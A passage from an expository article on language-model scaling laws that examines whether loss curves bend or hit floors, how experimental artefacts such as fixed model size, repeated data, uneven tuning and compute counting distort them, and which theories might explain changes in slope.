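The floor of 3.18 for natural language is not a limit for language models in general. The largest AdamW model described above reached about 2.5 nats on similar web text with nearly the same vocabulary. The models with the 3.18 floor had only a few layers and a context of 50 tokens, so part of that floor comes from their limited design.

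The model-size exponent also depended strongly on which of the four kinds of text the model was learning. It was about 0.98 for word pairs, so doubling the model roughly halves the loss above the offset. It was 0.55 and 0.50 for the one- and two-layer imitations, where halving that loss takes about 3.5 and 4 times the parameters, and 0.35 for natural language with the standard initialisation, where it takes about 7 times. The data exponent stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

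The recipe also mattered. With maximal update parameterisation, another scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates as models grow, the model-size exponent for natural language was about 0.5, and the best amount of training text grew faster than the number of parameters. If this holds at larger scale, a ladder of models trained with 20 tokens per parameter would move away from the compute-optimal frontier, and its curve would bend for that reason alone.

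### Refitting Pythia and Hoffmann's data

Barkeshli and colleagues also returned to two existing sets of language models. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so its members differ mainly in size. Earlier work had fitted a straight line to the losses of six of these models on logarithmic axes. Adding a constant loss floor to the fit nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. But because all six models had the same amount of data, the fitted floor is not the true floor, and neither exponent describes how loss falls along the compute-optimal frontier.

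Their second reanalysis found a clearer departure from the standard law. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues assumes loss falls with data at the same exponent for every model size. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the original runs with a separate curve for each model size. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, compared with 0.37 for a single formula fitted to all the runs. The separate curves had about one sixth of the mean squared error, but they used far more constants. The difference nearly disappears along the frontier, where the exponent for compute was 0.16 with a flexible fit and 0.18 with Hoffmann's formula. A two-resource law can therefore be wrong in detail without a visible break in the curve that forecasters usually extend.

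All these exponents are less certain than their error bars suggest, because the reported confidence intervals do not account for the choice of sizes to fit. In nearly every case, including Hoffmann's data, the fitted constants changed with the range of sizes included. The exponents would shift in this way if the true curve did not have the fitted form, but noise has the same effect when the fit includes only a few sizes.

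### Ladders that look straight

Some recent studies report no curvature. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares ordinary language models, which predict one token at a time, with diffusion models, which start from a scrambled or masked sequence and refine all of it over several steps. The researchers used one dataset and Hoffmann's method to find the lowest loss at each of five compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. On logarithmic axes, the best losses of every model type lay close to a straight line. The slopes were similar, and the lines differed mainly in height. To match the loss of an ordinary model, the best diffusion method needed about 14 times the compute and the worst about 32 times.

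The range is too short to show a bend like the one in the AdamW ladder. Between 6×10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, compute grows only 17-fold, and the AdamW curve with a floor departs from a straight line by at most about 0.003 nats, or 0.1% of the loss. Five points could not reveal this unless the losses were exceptionally precise. The researchers later trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, using far more compute, but they changed the dataset and vocabulary, so the losses of these models cannot be used to extend the line.

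Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, also use a straight line, between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. They trained 30 small GPT-style models of different widths and depths, then tested whether a statistical model could predict training curves for sizes outside its training data. Their method assumes a straight line, and they did not compare it with a curved form. Their frontier includes losses recorded during training as well as those from finished runs. Like Barkeshli and colleagues, they warn that the fitted law depends on the range of compute and on which curves the fit includes.

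### Range of the evidence

The table puts these experiments beside the two older studies that set the pattern for them.

| Study | Range | Formula | Reported shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Up to about 2×10^21 FLOP | Power law, no floor | Straight |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP | Floor and power law | Slope differs between parts of the frontier |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* | 4×10^16 to 7×10^20 FLOP | One or two power laws, with and without a floor | Gentle bend |
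| The same paper's refit of GPT-4 data | About ten orders of magnitude, up to GPT-4 | Power law, with and without a floor | Clear bend; a floor is sufficient |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, natural language | About 3 to 200 million parameters (two-layer models) | Floor and power law | Curved; far better fit than an exponential |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, Pythia refit | Six models, 300 billion tokens each | Power law, with and without a floor | Curved; a floor nearly doubles the exponent |
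| *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* | 6×10^18 to 10^20 FLOP | Power law, no floor | Straight |
| Schram and colleagues | 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP | Power law, no floor | Straight by assumption |

Apart from Kaplan's, the straight-line results come from the shortest ranges, and none of these three studies fitted a loss floor. Where researchers compared fits with and without a floor, including the floor gave the better fit.

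The controlled scaling experiments all stop far below frontier scale. The survey of exponents estimates that GPT-3 used about 3×10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 more than 4×10^24. The largest AdamW run used about 400 times less compute than GPT-3 and at least 5,000 times less than GPT-4, and developers have trained larger models since. Hoffmann's largest compute budget was about 100 times smaller than GPT-3's. Only the GPT-4 data reach that scale, and they measure performance on code.

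Extended to 4×10^24 FLOP, the three AdamW fits predict losses of 1.74 nats for the straight line with no floor, 1.82 for the curve with two exponents, and 1.86 for the curve with one exponent and a floor. A single well-tuned run at that scale could probably rule out the straight line, but the two curves differ there by only about 0.04 nats, even though one has a floor near 1 nat and the other a floor near 0.1.

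## Bends caused by how the experiment was run

A loss curve can bend because the experimenters stopped scaling one resource, tuned some models better than others, or counted compute in a way that distorts one end of the plot. These bends can look exactly like a real floor or break, but they don't show how many more resources it takes to lower the loss when models are scaled and tuned well.

### One resource stays fixed

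The two-resource law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, shows how large the effect can be. If a developer adds data but keeps the model at one size, B/D^β shrinks toward zero while A/N^α stays the same, so the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, above the true floor of E. If she adds only parameters, it levels off at E + B/D^β. The table shows this for the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, which Pearce and Song (2024) list in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, α = 0.339, B = 410.7 and β = 0.285.

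| Compute (FLOP) | Model and data balanced | Model fixed at 1 billion parameters | Data fixed at 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^18 | 3.02 | 3.17 | 3.06 |
| 6×10^19 | 2.62 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 6×10^20 | 2.34 | 2.35 | 2.44 |
| 6×10^21 | 2.15 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| 6×10^22 | 2.01 | 2.13 | 2.31 |
| Limit | 1.69 | 2.05 | 2.27 |

The billion-parameter model is close to the best size between 6×10^19 and 6×10^20 FLOP, and its loss there stays within about 0.01 nats of the frontier. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, its measured slope is 0.015, about half the frontier's 0.029. Fitting a floor to this column would give about 2.05 nats, which is 0.36 too high. The corrected constants from the 2024 replication raise the true floor to 1.82, but the fitted floor would still be 0.36 too high.

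Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, measured the passage between the two regimes in machine translation. They trained transformers of 170 to 800 million parameters on 500,000 to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. For each model they fitted the second of the two "shifted" power laws described earlier:

L = a·(1/D + c)^p

The constant c is smaller for models with more capacity, and the exponent p was about 1/4. Differentiating gives a measured slope of p/(1 + cD), and the loss levels off at a·c^p. At cD = 1, the slope is half its initial value and the loss is 19% above its limit. At cD = 10, the slope is 0.023 and the loss is 2.4% above its limit.

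Five models with very different shapes shared the same a and p and differed only in c. A larger model's loss curve therefore bends at a larger dataset size, which would not happen if the bend came from the lowest loss the task allows.

### Repeated data

A ladder that holds the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter can also run short of fresh text, so that its larger models have to read the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended Hoffmann's law to this case by giving repeated tokens a decaying value, and found that repetition helps, but with diminishing returns. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) shows that under this extended law, U unique tokens are worth at most (1 + R*)·U fresh ones, however often a model reads them, where R* is a fitted constant. At that limit the data term of the loss stops falling, as in the last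 column of the table.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that heavy repetition can do more harm than this. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over web text and compared each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss followed

extra loss = 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)·N/U

Here R is the number of passes and N is the total number of parameters, including the vocabulary tables. About a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A law that only discounts repeated tokens cannot produce this result, because it never gives them a negative value.

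For a ladder trained on a finite corpus at 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives z = R(R − 1)/20, ignoring the vocabulary tables. The extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte at 4 passes, 0.06 at 8 and 0.29 at 16, or about 0.03, 0.17 and 0.8 nats per token at roughly four bytes per token. Each doubling of the passes comes with a doubling of the model and four times the compute, which would normally lower a loss of 3 nats by about 0.2. The curve would therefore nearly flatten between 4 and 8 passes and turn upward by 16, even though the way loss falls with fresh data would not have changed.

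Chai and Xiong also measured this turn directly. With one billion unique tokens, a model of 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes and a model of 2 billion after about 4. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes on web text stayed near 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained without weight decay or dropout, two techniques that discourage memorisation. They expect weight decay to reduce the harm from repetition, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Running out of new text is a real obstacle for a developer, and later sections discuss it for the largest labs, but a plateau of this kind comes from the limited size of the corpus, not from reaching the lowest loss possible on the language.

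### Uneven tuning

Experimenters choose a model's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of examples in each update, before training it. Bad choices raise the loss, so if models of different scales are not equally well tuned, the shape of the loss curve across them is distorted.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how much tuning a reliable curve requires. They drew hyperparameters at random for models of 4 to 268 million parameters, with more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes. They fitted the two-resource law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to guide their choices, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a clear law appeared but extrapolated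 weakly, and it became accurate only with 256.

They also tested the effect of learning-rate decay, which shrinks the updates toward zero at the end of training. Decay cut the squared error of the law's predictions on the test models by 98%, making the typical error about seven times smaller. This is an improvement in the law's accuracy, not a 98% drop in the models' own loss.

Small models are the main source of this problem because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Searching the same number of configurations at every model size therefore leaves the small models further from their best loss, which raises the left end of the curve.

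Poor tuning of the smaller models can produce a fitted floor that doesn't exist in the true curve. Suppose the true curve is a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, and four models are each trained with four times the compute of the one before. Their true losses are 4.00, 3.73, 3.48 and 3.25 nats. Now suppose that poor tuning raises the first three losses by 5%, 2% and 0.5%. A power law with a floor fits the four distorted points to within about 0.002 nats, but its floor is about 2.3 nats and its exponent about 0.16. The true loss would fall below that floor at about a thousand times the compute of the largest model.

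Errors at the largest model sizes bend the curve in a similar way. These models take the most compute to tune, so experimenters often train them once, with settings extrapolated from smaller ones. If those settings are poor, the last points are too high and the curve flattens as though it were approaching a limit.

Lourie and colleagues worked out how much an error in each model's loss changes the forecast when the fit is a straight line on log-log axes. With four evenly spaced models and a forecast one step beyond the largest, an error in the largest model's log-loss shifts the forecast by the full error, an error in the third model's shifts it by half, and an error in the second model's has no effect. If the smallest model's log-loss is too high, the line tilts and the forecast is too low by half the error. Extending their formula to a forecast three steps beyond the largest model multiplies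 the largest model's error by 1.6 and the smallest's by −1.1. Errors at the two ends therefore tilt the curve the most, while errors in the middle mostly show up as scatter or curvature.

Even careful tuning does not determine the floor precisely. When the researchers fitted separate samples, each with 128 runs on the same four small sizes, the curves agreed near the data but their floors varied widely. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two transformer designs, which place the normalisation layers (steps that rescale the network's internal signals) either before or after each block. The "before" design scaled better over the tested range. When each design had its own fitted floor, the "after" design appeared to overtake it at larger scale, but with a shared floor the "before" design stayed ahead.

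### Warm-up, counting and data mix

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced several such distortions in the scaling experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. They reproduced the original setup and corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs.

Kaplan's compute count left out the vocabulary table at the network's output, which understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model, and the best stopping point for many small models came before this warm-up ended. The batches were also so large that small models near the optimum received only a few hundred updates.

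At low compute, a shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats, while at higher compute neither changed it much. The overlong warm-up and poor tuning had therefore made the left end of the curve too steep. Learning-rate decay helped more as compute grew, so a ladder trained without it looks flatter than it should. The errors from uncounted compute and poorly trained small models happened to nearly cancel, so the loss curve from the faulty reproduction lay almost on top of the fully corrected one. A familiar-looking curve is therefore weak evidence that the method behind it was sound.

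The faults also distorted the choice of model size. On one web dataset, the best number of parameters appeared to grow as C^0.84 in the reproduction and as C^0.50 after all the corrections. A ladder of models built on the C^0.84 rule would add parameters much faster than data, so its larger models would move toward the data-limited column of the table above.

Pearce and Song calculated the effect of leaving the vocabulary tables out of the model sizes and compute. They assumed Hoffmann's fitted law was true and simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. By their formula, the tables account for most of the compute in a model with 1 million other parameters but only about 5% in one with 1 billion, the same pattern as in the AdamW ladder.

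A straight line then fitted Pearce and Song's simulated losses well, with a slope of 0.066 or 0.069 depending on the constants, close to the 0.057 they attribute to Kaplan. When they counted total compute, the same losses curved visibly and a power law with a floor fitted better. The choice of what to count can therefore hide a bend as well as create one. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and always including a floor in the fit.

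Lourie and colleagues disagree about how much this matters. They compared six ways of counting and obtained a reasonable law from each. The two findings are compatible because Lourie and colleagues asked whether a law emerges at all, while Pearce and Song asked whether its exponent stays the same when the definition changes.

A change in the training text can also shift a loss curve. Bansal and colleagues varied the quality of their translation data by filtering it and by adding random noise. The exponent barely changed, so the curves were parallel. With an exponent of 1/4, a dataset that gives a 10% higher loss requires about 46% more data to reach the same loss, at any scale. If experimenters swapped one such dataset for another partway through a series of runs of increasing size, the curve would jump once and then continue at its old slope.

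Some substitutions do change the slope. In back-translation, a model produces artificial training pairs by translating sentences in the target language back into the source language. Bansal and colleagues found that training on such pairs could significantly worsen the exponent. A ladder that used natural text for its small models and generated text for its large ones could therefore show a real break caused by the substitution rather than by scale. A new mix may also change the floor, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others.

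### Checks for an artefact

The easiest clue to a bend's cause is where it falls in the range of model sizes. Errors in counting compute, long warm-ups and sparse hyperparameter searches mostly affect small models, so an experimenter can drop the smallest models, recount compute in several ways and fit again. If the bend disappears, she has little reason to expect it at larger scale. Investigating a bend among the largest models requires new training runs, because a shortage of one resource, repeated data and badly extrapolated settings all have their largest effect there.

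To test whether a fixed resource caused a plateau, a researcher can train a larger model on the same data and the same model on more fresh data. If the loss in either run falls clearly below the plateau, the plateau was not the floor. For a ladder that scales both resources together, she can instead vary the number of tokens per parameter on both sides of the bend. When that ratio is constant, the model-size and data terms of the two-resource law shrink together, and the fit can hardly tell them apart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that laws fitted along a single ratio predicted runs at other ratios poorly, with an average R² of 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's.

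Hyperparameter tuning needs its own test at both the smallest and largest model sizes. Lourie and colleagues check whether the best results of a random search follow the statistical distribution expected near an optimum, and treat a mismatch as a sign that the search missed it. A simpler test is to enlarge the search and see whether the point on the loss curve moves. This is practical for small models, since 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters take as much compute as one run with a billion. For the largest models, where a bend matters most for forecasts, few groups have the compute to repeat the search.

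The usual final check is a larger run that was not used in the fit. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well only for their fully tuned ladder. They later trained a model with 901 million parameters, using about 8×10^19 FLOP, and its loss fell on the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of well-chosen hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues likewise treat a missing scaling law as a sign of a probable fault in the hyperparameters, model or code.

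That rule is useful for finding mistakes, but it assumes that loss follows a smooth law, which a break would contradict. If experimenters keep tuning until the points line up, they may tune some models harder than others and remove a real break along with the errors. It would be fairer to fix the number of tuning runs at every scale in advance, with enough runs that doubling the number no longer changes the best loss, and to accept whatever shape results.

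## Why slopes might change: theory and measurements inside training runs

A bend that survives these checks must come from the way networks learn. Theorists have found several mechanisms that change the slope of a loss curve, mostly in models much simpler than a transformer. Some slow progress past the break, and others speed it up. Few can be used to calculate where the break would fall for a real language model. Two recent studies also looked for changes of slope inside training runs.

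### Which resource is the bottleneck

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two ways in which loss depends on data or model size. One is the resolution-limited regime, in which either data or model size grows while the other is effectively unlimited. They treat the data as lying on a d-dimensional surface that the network divides into finer regions as it gets more examples or parameters. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many examples or parameters, so the loss falls as a power law with an exponent proportional to 1/d. When they trained networks to imitate another network on inputs of known dimension, the exponents were close to 4/d. The match was less clear on standard image datasets.

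In the variance-limited regime, either the dataset or the network width grows while the other stays fixed, and the loss approaches a limit that depends on the fixed one. The gap to that limit comes from chance, such as which examples were in the training set. It shrinks in proportion to 1/D as the number of examples D grows, or to 1/width as the network widens, whatever the dataset or architecture. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this exponent of 1 with networks of about 1,000 parameters trained on much larger datasets, and with very wide networks trained on about 100 examples.

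A model of fixed size passes from the resolution-limited to the variance-limited regime as its data grows. The gap between its loss and the model's own limit then closes faster, but that limit is above the true floor, so the raw loss flattens, as it did for the fixed-size model in the table of artefacts. In theory the change comes somewhere between having far fewer examples than parameters and having far more, which is too vague to locate it for a language model.

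A ladder that keeps data and model size in balance should not go through this transition. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that in linear models the bottleneck resource always has the resolution-limited exponent, while the other resources have an exponent of 1. The slope therefore changes when the bottleneck changes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that variance-limited scaling matters little while developers keep increasing both data and parameters, though it could matter if data runs short. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, are consistent with this view because both are far from 1.

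A fitted exponent can be matched to the wrong regime, however. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concludes that its chemistry models are variance-limited in size and that data is now the main bottleneck. But for deep networks, Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 for width. Because the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of width, the matching exponent for parameters would be 0.5, and a value of 1 fits only if the network behaves like a linear model. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) adds more broadly that it is unclear how these theories apply to large language models.

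### A slowdown worked through in kernel regression

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, derived a break at which progress slows. Kernel regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. Training sets only the weights, which makes the mathematics tractable. Very wide neural networks can behave similarly. The paper measures mean squared error rather than cross-entropy. The labels contain random noise of variance σ², which no model can predict, so the error cannot fall below σ².

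Leaving out constant factors, the result takes only a few steps. Rank the features k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most variable to the least. Assume that feature k accounts for a share of the target proportional to k^(-(1+s)), so a larger s means that fewer features carry most of what there is to learn. If the model has fitted the first M features and none of the others, the error from the missing ones is the sum of their shares:

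unlearned part ≈ M^(-s)

The model has to estimate the weight of each fitted feature from D noisy labels, which adds an error of about σ²/D per feature:

noise part ≈ σ²·M/D

The training procedure includes a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and a weaker penalty lets the model fit more features. Cui and colleagues let the penalty shrink as a power of D, so M grows as D^h with h no larger than 1. Substituting this into the two parts gives

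excess error ≈ D^(-hs) + σ²·D^(-(1−h))

This is a sum of two power laws, like the formula for a slowing curve given earlier. With little data and fairly clean labels, the unlearned part dominates because σ² makes the noise part small. If h is greater than 1/(1+s), the noise part has the smaller exponent and takes over at about

D ≈ σ^(-2/(h(1+s)−1))

If h is smaller than 1/(1+s), the penalty is strong enough to suppress the noise at every scale, and there is no break. The table uses s = 1, h = 0.75 and σ = 0.1, so the break comes at 10,000 examples.

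| Examples | Unlearned part | Noise part | Excess error | Slope of excess error | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.50 | 0.0020 |
| 1 million | 0.00003 | 0.00032 | 0.00035 | 0.30 | 0.00020 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.25 | 0.00002 |

Halving the excess error takes about 2.5 times as much data well before the break and 16 times as much well after it.

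The last column shows the error with the best penalty for each dataset size. The exponent is then s/(1+s), or 0.5 in this example, compared with 1 for noise-free labels. Tuning the penalty therefore reduces the slowdown but cannot remove it. With no penalty, h equals 1 and the noise part stops shrinking, so the total error levels off above the floor.

Cui and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits and clothes and on measurements of superconductors, adding noise to the labels. They estimated the exponents from the data rather than from the learning curves, and their estimates imply values of s between about 0.25 and 0.36. The predicted slopes matched the measured ones well. For images of T-shirts and coats, a single curve without a penalty showed both the steady decline and the plateau. With the best penalty, the two predicted exponents for these images were only about 0.34 and 0.25,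 and the experiment never reached the slower decline. For the superconductors, the predicted slopes were too close to tell apart.

The position of the break depends strongly on the noise. With the best penalty and s below 1, the break comes at D ≈ σ^(-2/s). For s = 0.34, this is about 60 examples when σ = 0.5 and about 800,000 when σ = 0.1. Cui and colleagues warn that with little noise, the slower rate may appear only with an astronomical amount of data.

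Nobody has measured the equivalents of s and σ for a language model. Even a perfect reader would find text hard to predict, so if the analogy with kernel regression held, the noise would be large and the break would probably have come at a small scale. The slopes that developers see today would then already be the shallower slopes that follow the break. The analogy is loose because kernel regression, unlike a transformer, cannot learn its features during training.

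### Scaling collapse

Kernel regression describes what happens as data grows, but a forecaster needs the compute-optimal frontier. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to test whether that frontier is a single power law. The researchers trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on tokenized images and chess game records, using the compute-optimal number of tokens for each model size. They subtracted the fitted floor from each loss curve and rescaled the curve so that run length and final excess loss both equalled 1.

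After rescaling, the loss curves for all model sizes were almost identical. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves varied less between model sizes than between repeated runs of one model, in some cases for the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

They also proved that the curves can match in this way only if the frontier is a power law, so a break in the frontier would rule out the match. On log-log axes, rescaling moves a curve without changing its shape. If every model's curve is a shifted copy of the same curve, the frontier touches each copy at the corresponding point and so has the same slope everywhere.

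The test covers an eightfold range of model sizes, or about a 64-fold range of compute if data grows in proportion to parameters. This range is too narrow to rule out a bend as gentle as the one in the AdamW ladder. Neither dataset was natural text, and Qiu and colleagues chose the floor that best fits a power law, which favours a match. A mismatch would not prove a break either, because poor scaling choices also cause mismatches. When Qiu and colleagues let the training data for the chess models grow as the 1.2 power of model size instead of the 1.02 power, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves no longer matched.

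With a constant learning rate, the image results fit a simple formula, with t for the tokens seen so far:

L = E + t^(-μ) + N^(-ν)

This is the two-resource law of Hoffmann and colleagues, applied to every moment of a run, with units chosen so that the constants in front are 1. It explains why a run can bend even when the frontier is straight. With Hoffmann's exponents for data and model size as μ and ν, the slope of the excess loss within a run is about 0.23 when the model has seen 1% of its compute-optimal number of tokens, 0.15 when it has seen that number, and 0.07 when it has seen 100 times as many. These slopes are the same for every model size, and the frontier has an exponent of 0.15 at every scale.

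Qiu and colleagues also analyse a more general formula, which they trace to theoretical models published in 2024 by Paquette and colleagues and by Bordelon and colleagues. In this formula, the excess loss is a sum of several terms, each a power of training tokens multiplied by a power of model size. The sum can produce breaks along the frontier. If every term is positive, the frontier can only become shallower, as with the two-term sum described earlier. The position of each break depends on the size of every term, and for a real language model those sizes could be found only by fitting the formula to its losses.

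### A long tail of patterns

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent from the structure of the data. The theory treats a task as a long list of separate patterns, some common and most rare. The frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^(-z), with z greater than 1, which is the Zipf distribution familiar from word counts. A model learns common patterns first, and its excess loss is the total frequency of the patterns it has not learned. As the number of learned patterns, K, grows, the excess loss falls as K^(-(z−1)).

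The dataset limits K, the number of patterns a model can learn, because a model cannot learn a pattern it has never seen. The k-th pattern becomes likely to appear once D·k^(-z) is about 1, so K grows as D^(1/z) and the excess loss falls as D^(-(z−1)/z). If a model must see a pattern several times to learn it, the curve shifts but the exponent stays the same. Model size also limits K. Zou and colleagues assume that K grows as N^γ, with γ at most 1, which gives an exponent of γ(z−1) for parameters. Matching the data exponent of Hoffmann and colleagues would require z ≈ 1.39, and matching their parameter exponent would then require γ ≈ 0.87.

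The formula for the data exponent is the same as the one for kernel regression with noise and the best penalty, with z − 1 in place of s. In kernel regression noisy labels limit learning, whereas here the limit is that some patterns have not yet appeared in the data. A measured data exponent of 0.28 is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

In this theory, progress can slow when the bottleneck changes. Zou and colleagues approximate the excess loss as the largest of three limits, set by model size, data and optimisation. If each limit falls as a power of compute, the one that falls most slowly eventually becomes the largest and sets the slope. They argue that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules for dividing compute between parameters and data solve the same problem under different bottlenecks.

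The curve would also break if the pattern frequencies departed from the Zipf law beyond some rank R. The excess loss would fall faster if patterns beyond R became rare more quickly than the law predicts, because little would be left to learn, and more slowly if they became rare more slowly. The break would come at a dataset size proportional to R^z, but R is unknown because nobody has a ranked list of the patterns in natural language.

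The list of patterns could also be finite. Zhao and Ren show that the excess loss then eventually falls exponentially instead of as a power law. Progress measured by excess loss speeds up near the end of the list, but the raw loss stops at the floor once no patterns remain to learn.

Their formula also implies that improvement could end with little warning. Long before models can learn the last patterns, a finite list produces the same curve as an endless one, minus the error that the missing patterns would have contributed. The curve is a power law minus a constant, and a fit will treat this constant as part of the floor. Suppose the true floor is 1.5 nats and the missing patterns would have contributed 0.2 nats. The early runs would follow a power law toward 1.3 nats, but the loss would stop falling at 1.5, so a forecast fitted to those runs would be too optimistic however precise the measurements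 were.

### An abrupt slowdown early in training

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, 2025) measured a break within single training runs. They trained transformers of 14 to 472 million parameters for about 130 billion tokens each and also used the published loss curves of two larger models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. On log-log axes, each curve looked like two straight segments, steep early in training and much shallower afterwards. They call this change loss deceleration and measured it with the one-break formula of Caballero and colleagues.

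For five of the eight models, the table gives the slope after the break and the factor by which training steps must increase to cut the loss by a further 10% at that slope.

| Model | Step of the break | Loss at the break (nats) | Slope after the break | More steps for a 10% lower loss | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3,300 times | 3.88 |
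| 78 million parameters | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 190 times | 3.15 |
| 472 million parameters | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 20 times | 2.80 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 22 times | 2.40 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 7 times | 2.03 |

The slopes were between 0.17 and 0.28 before the break, so progress slows sharply after it, though less so in larger models. The break is also more gradual in the largest models. Based on the fitted widths, the change in slope goes from 10% to 90% complete as the number of steps grows 2.4-fold for the smallest model and 28-fold for OLMo-7B.

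Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning. After the break, an update that improves the predictions for some tokens worsens them for others, so the changes nearly cancel. They found that the share of the per-token changes that cancelled out rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown. This rise alone cuts the net improvement tenfold, while the shrinking size of the individual changes cuts it only 1.5-fold. However, the share would also rise as a model approached any plateau, because the losses of individual tokens keep fluctuating while their average barely moves. High cancellation therefore describes the slowdown at the level of tokens and need not be its cause.

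Part of the flattening comes from the fixed model size. The smallest model was trained on about 9,400 tokens per parameter, roughly 470 times the compute-optimal ratio of 20, and the 472-million-parameter model on 14 times that ratio. With Hoffmann's constants, the measured slope of a 14-million-parameter model would fall about fivefold between 100 million and 130 billion tokens even with constant exponents. But the two-resource law predicts that larger models bend later, and the larger models here slowed down at about the same step as the smaller ones or slightly earlier, so something specific to early training must also be involved. Mircea and colleagues suspect that OLMo-7B broke later than OLMo-1B because its learning rate took 5,000 steps to warm up instead of 2,000.

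The researchers also set the floor to zero to keep the fits stable, which understates the slopes of the excess loss, most of all for the largest models.

None of this implies a break across models, and the final losses of the six models trained for the study fall smoothly with size. The slope of loss against parameters is about 0.14 between the two smallest models and 0.05 between the two largest, with a gradual decline in between. All six models were trained on the same amount of text, so this curve is not the compute-optimal frontier. The break within each run came after about 2 to 3 billion tokens, so a model trained on trillions of tokens passes it in the first fraction of a percent of its training.

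A lack of further patterns to learn in the text did not cause the slowdown either. The smallest model's loss had nearly stopped falling at 3.9 nats, while the 472-million-parameter model reached 2.8 nats after reading the same number of tokens.

The results do cast doubt on the theory of Zou and colleagues. Its derivation for compute assumes that the gradients of different patterns, which indicate how each would change the weights, hardly interfere with one another. Mircea and colleagues found that the gradients of different tokens oppose each other almost completely. One pattern can help predict many tokens, so opposition between tokens' gradients need not mean that patterns' gradients oppose each other, but the assumption would need testing in a real model.

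### Tokens learned in steps

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of a long tail directly. They tracked the loss on each token in a fixed validation set during training. Typically a token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short interval and then stayed low. They fitted each drop with an S-shaped curve and called its midpoint the token's learning time. The learning times and the shapes of the drops were similar across runs with different random seeds, so they depend mostly on the token rather than on chance.

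The average loss is then the sum of many such drops. If a few tokens remain unlearned late in training, and their number falls as a power of training time, the average loss also follows a power law, even though no single token's loss does. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and found this kind of distribution, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer learned late. When they replaced every drop with the same average shape and kept only the learning times, they could still reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell.

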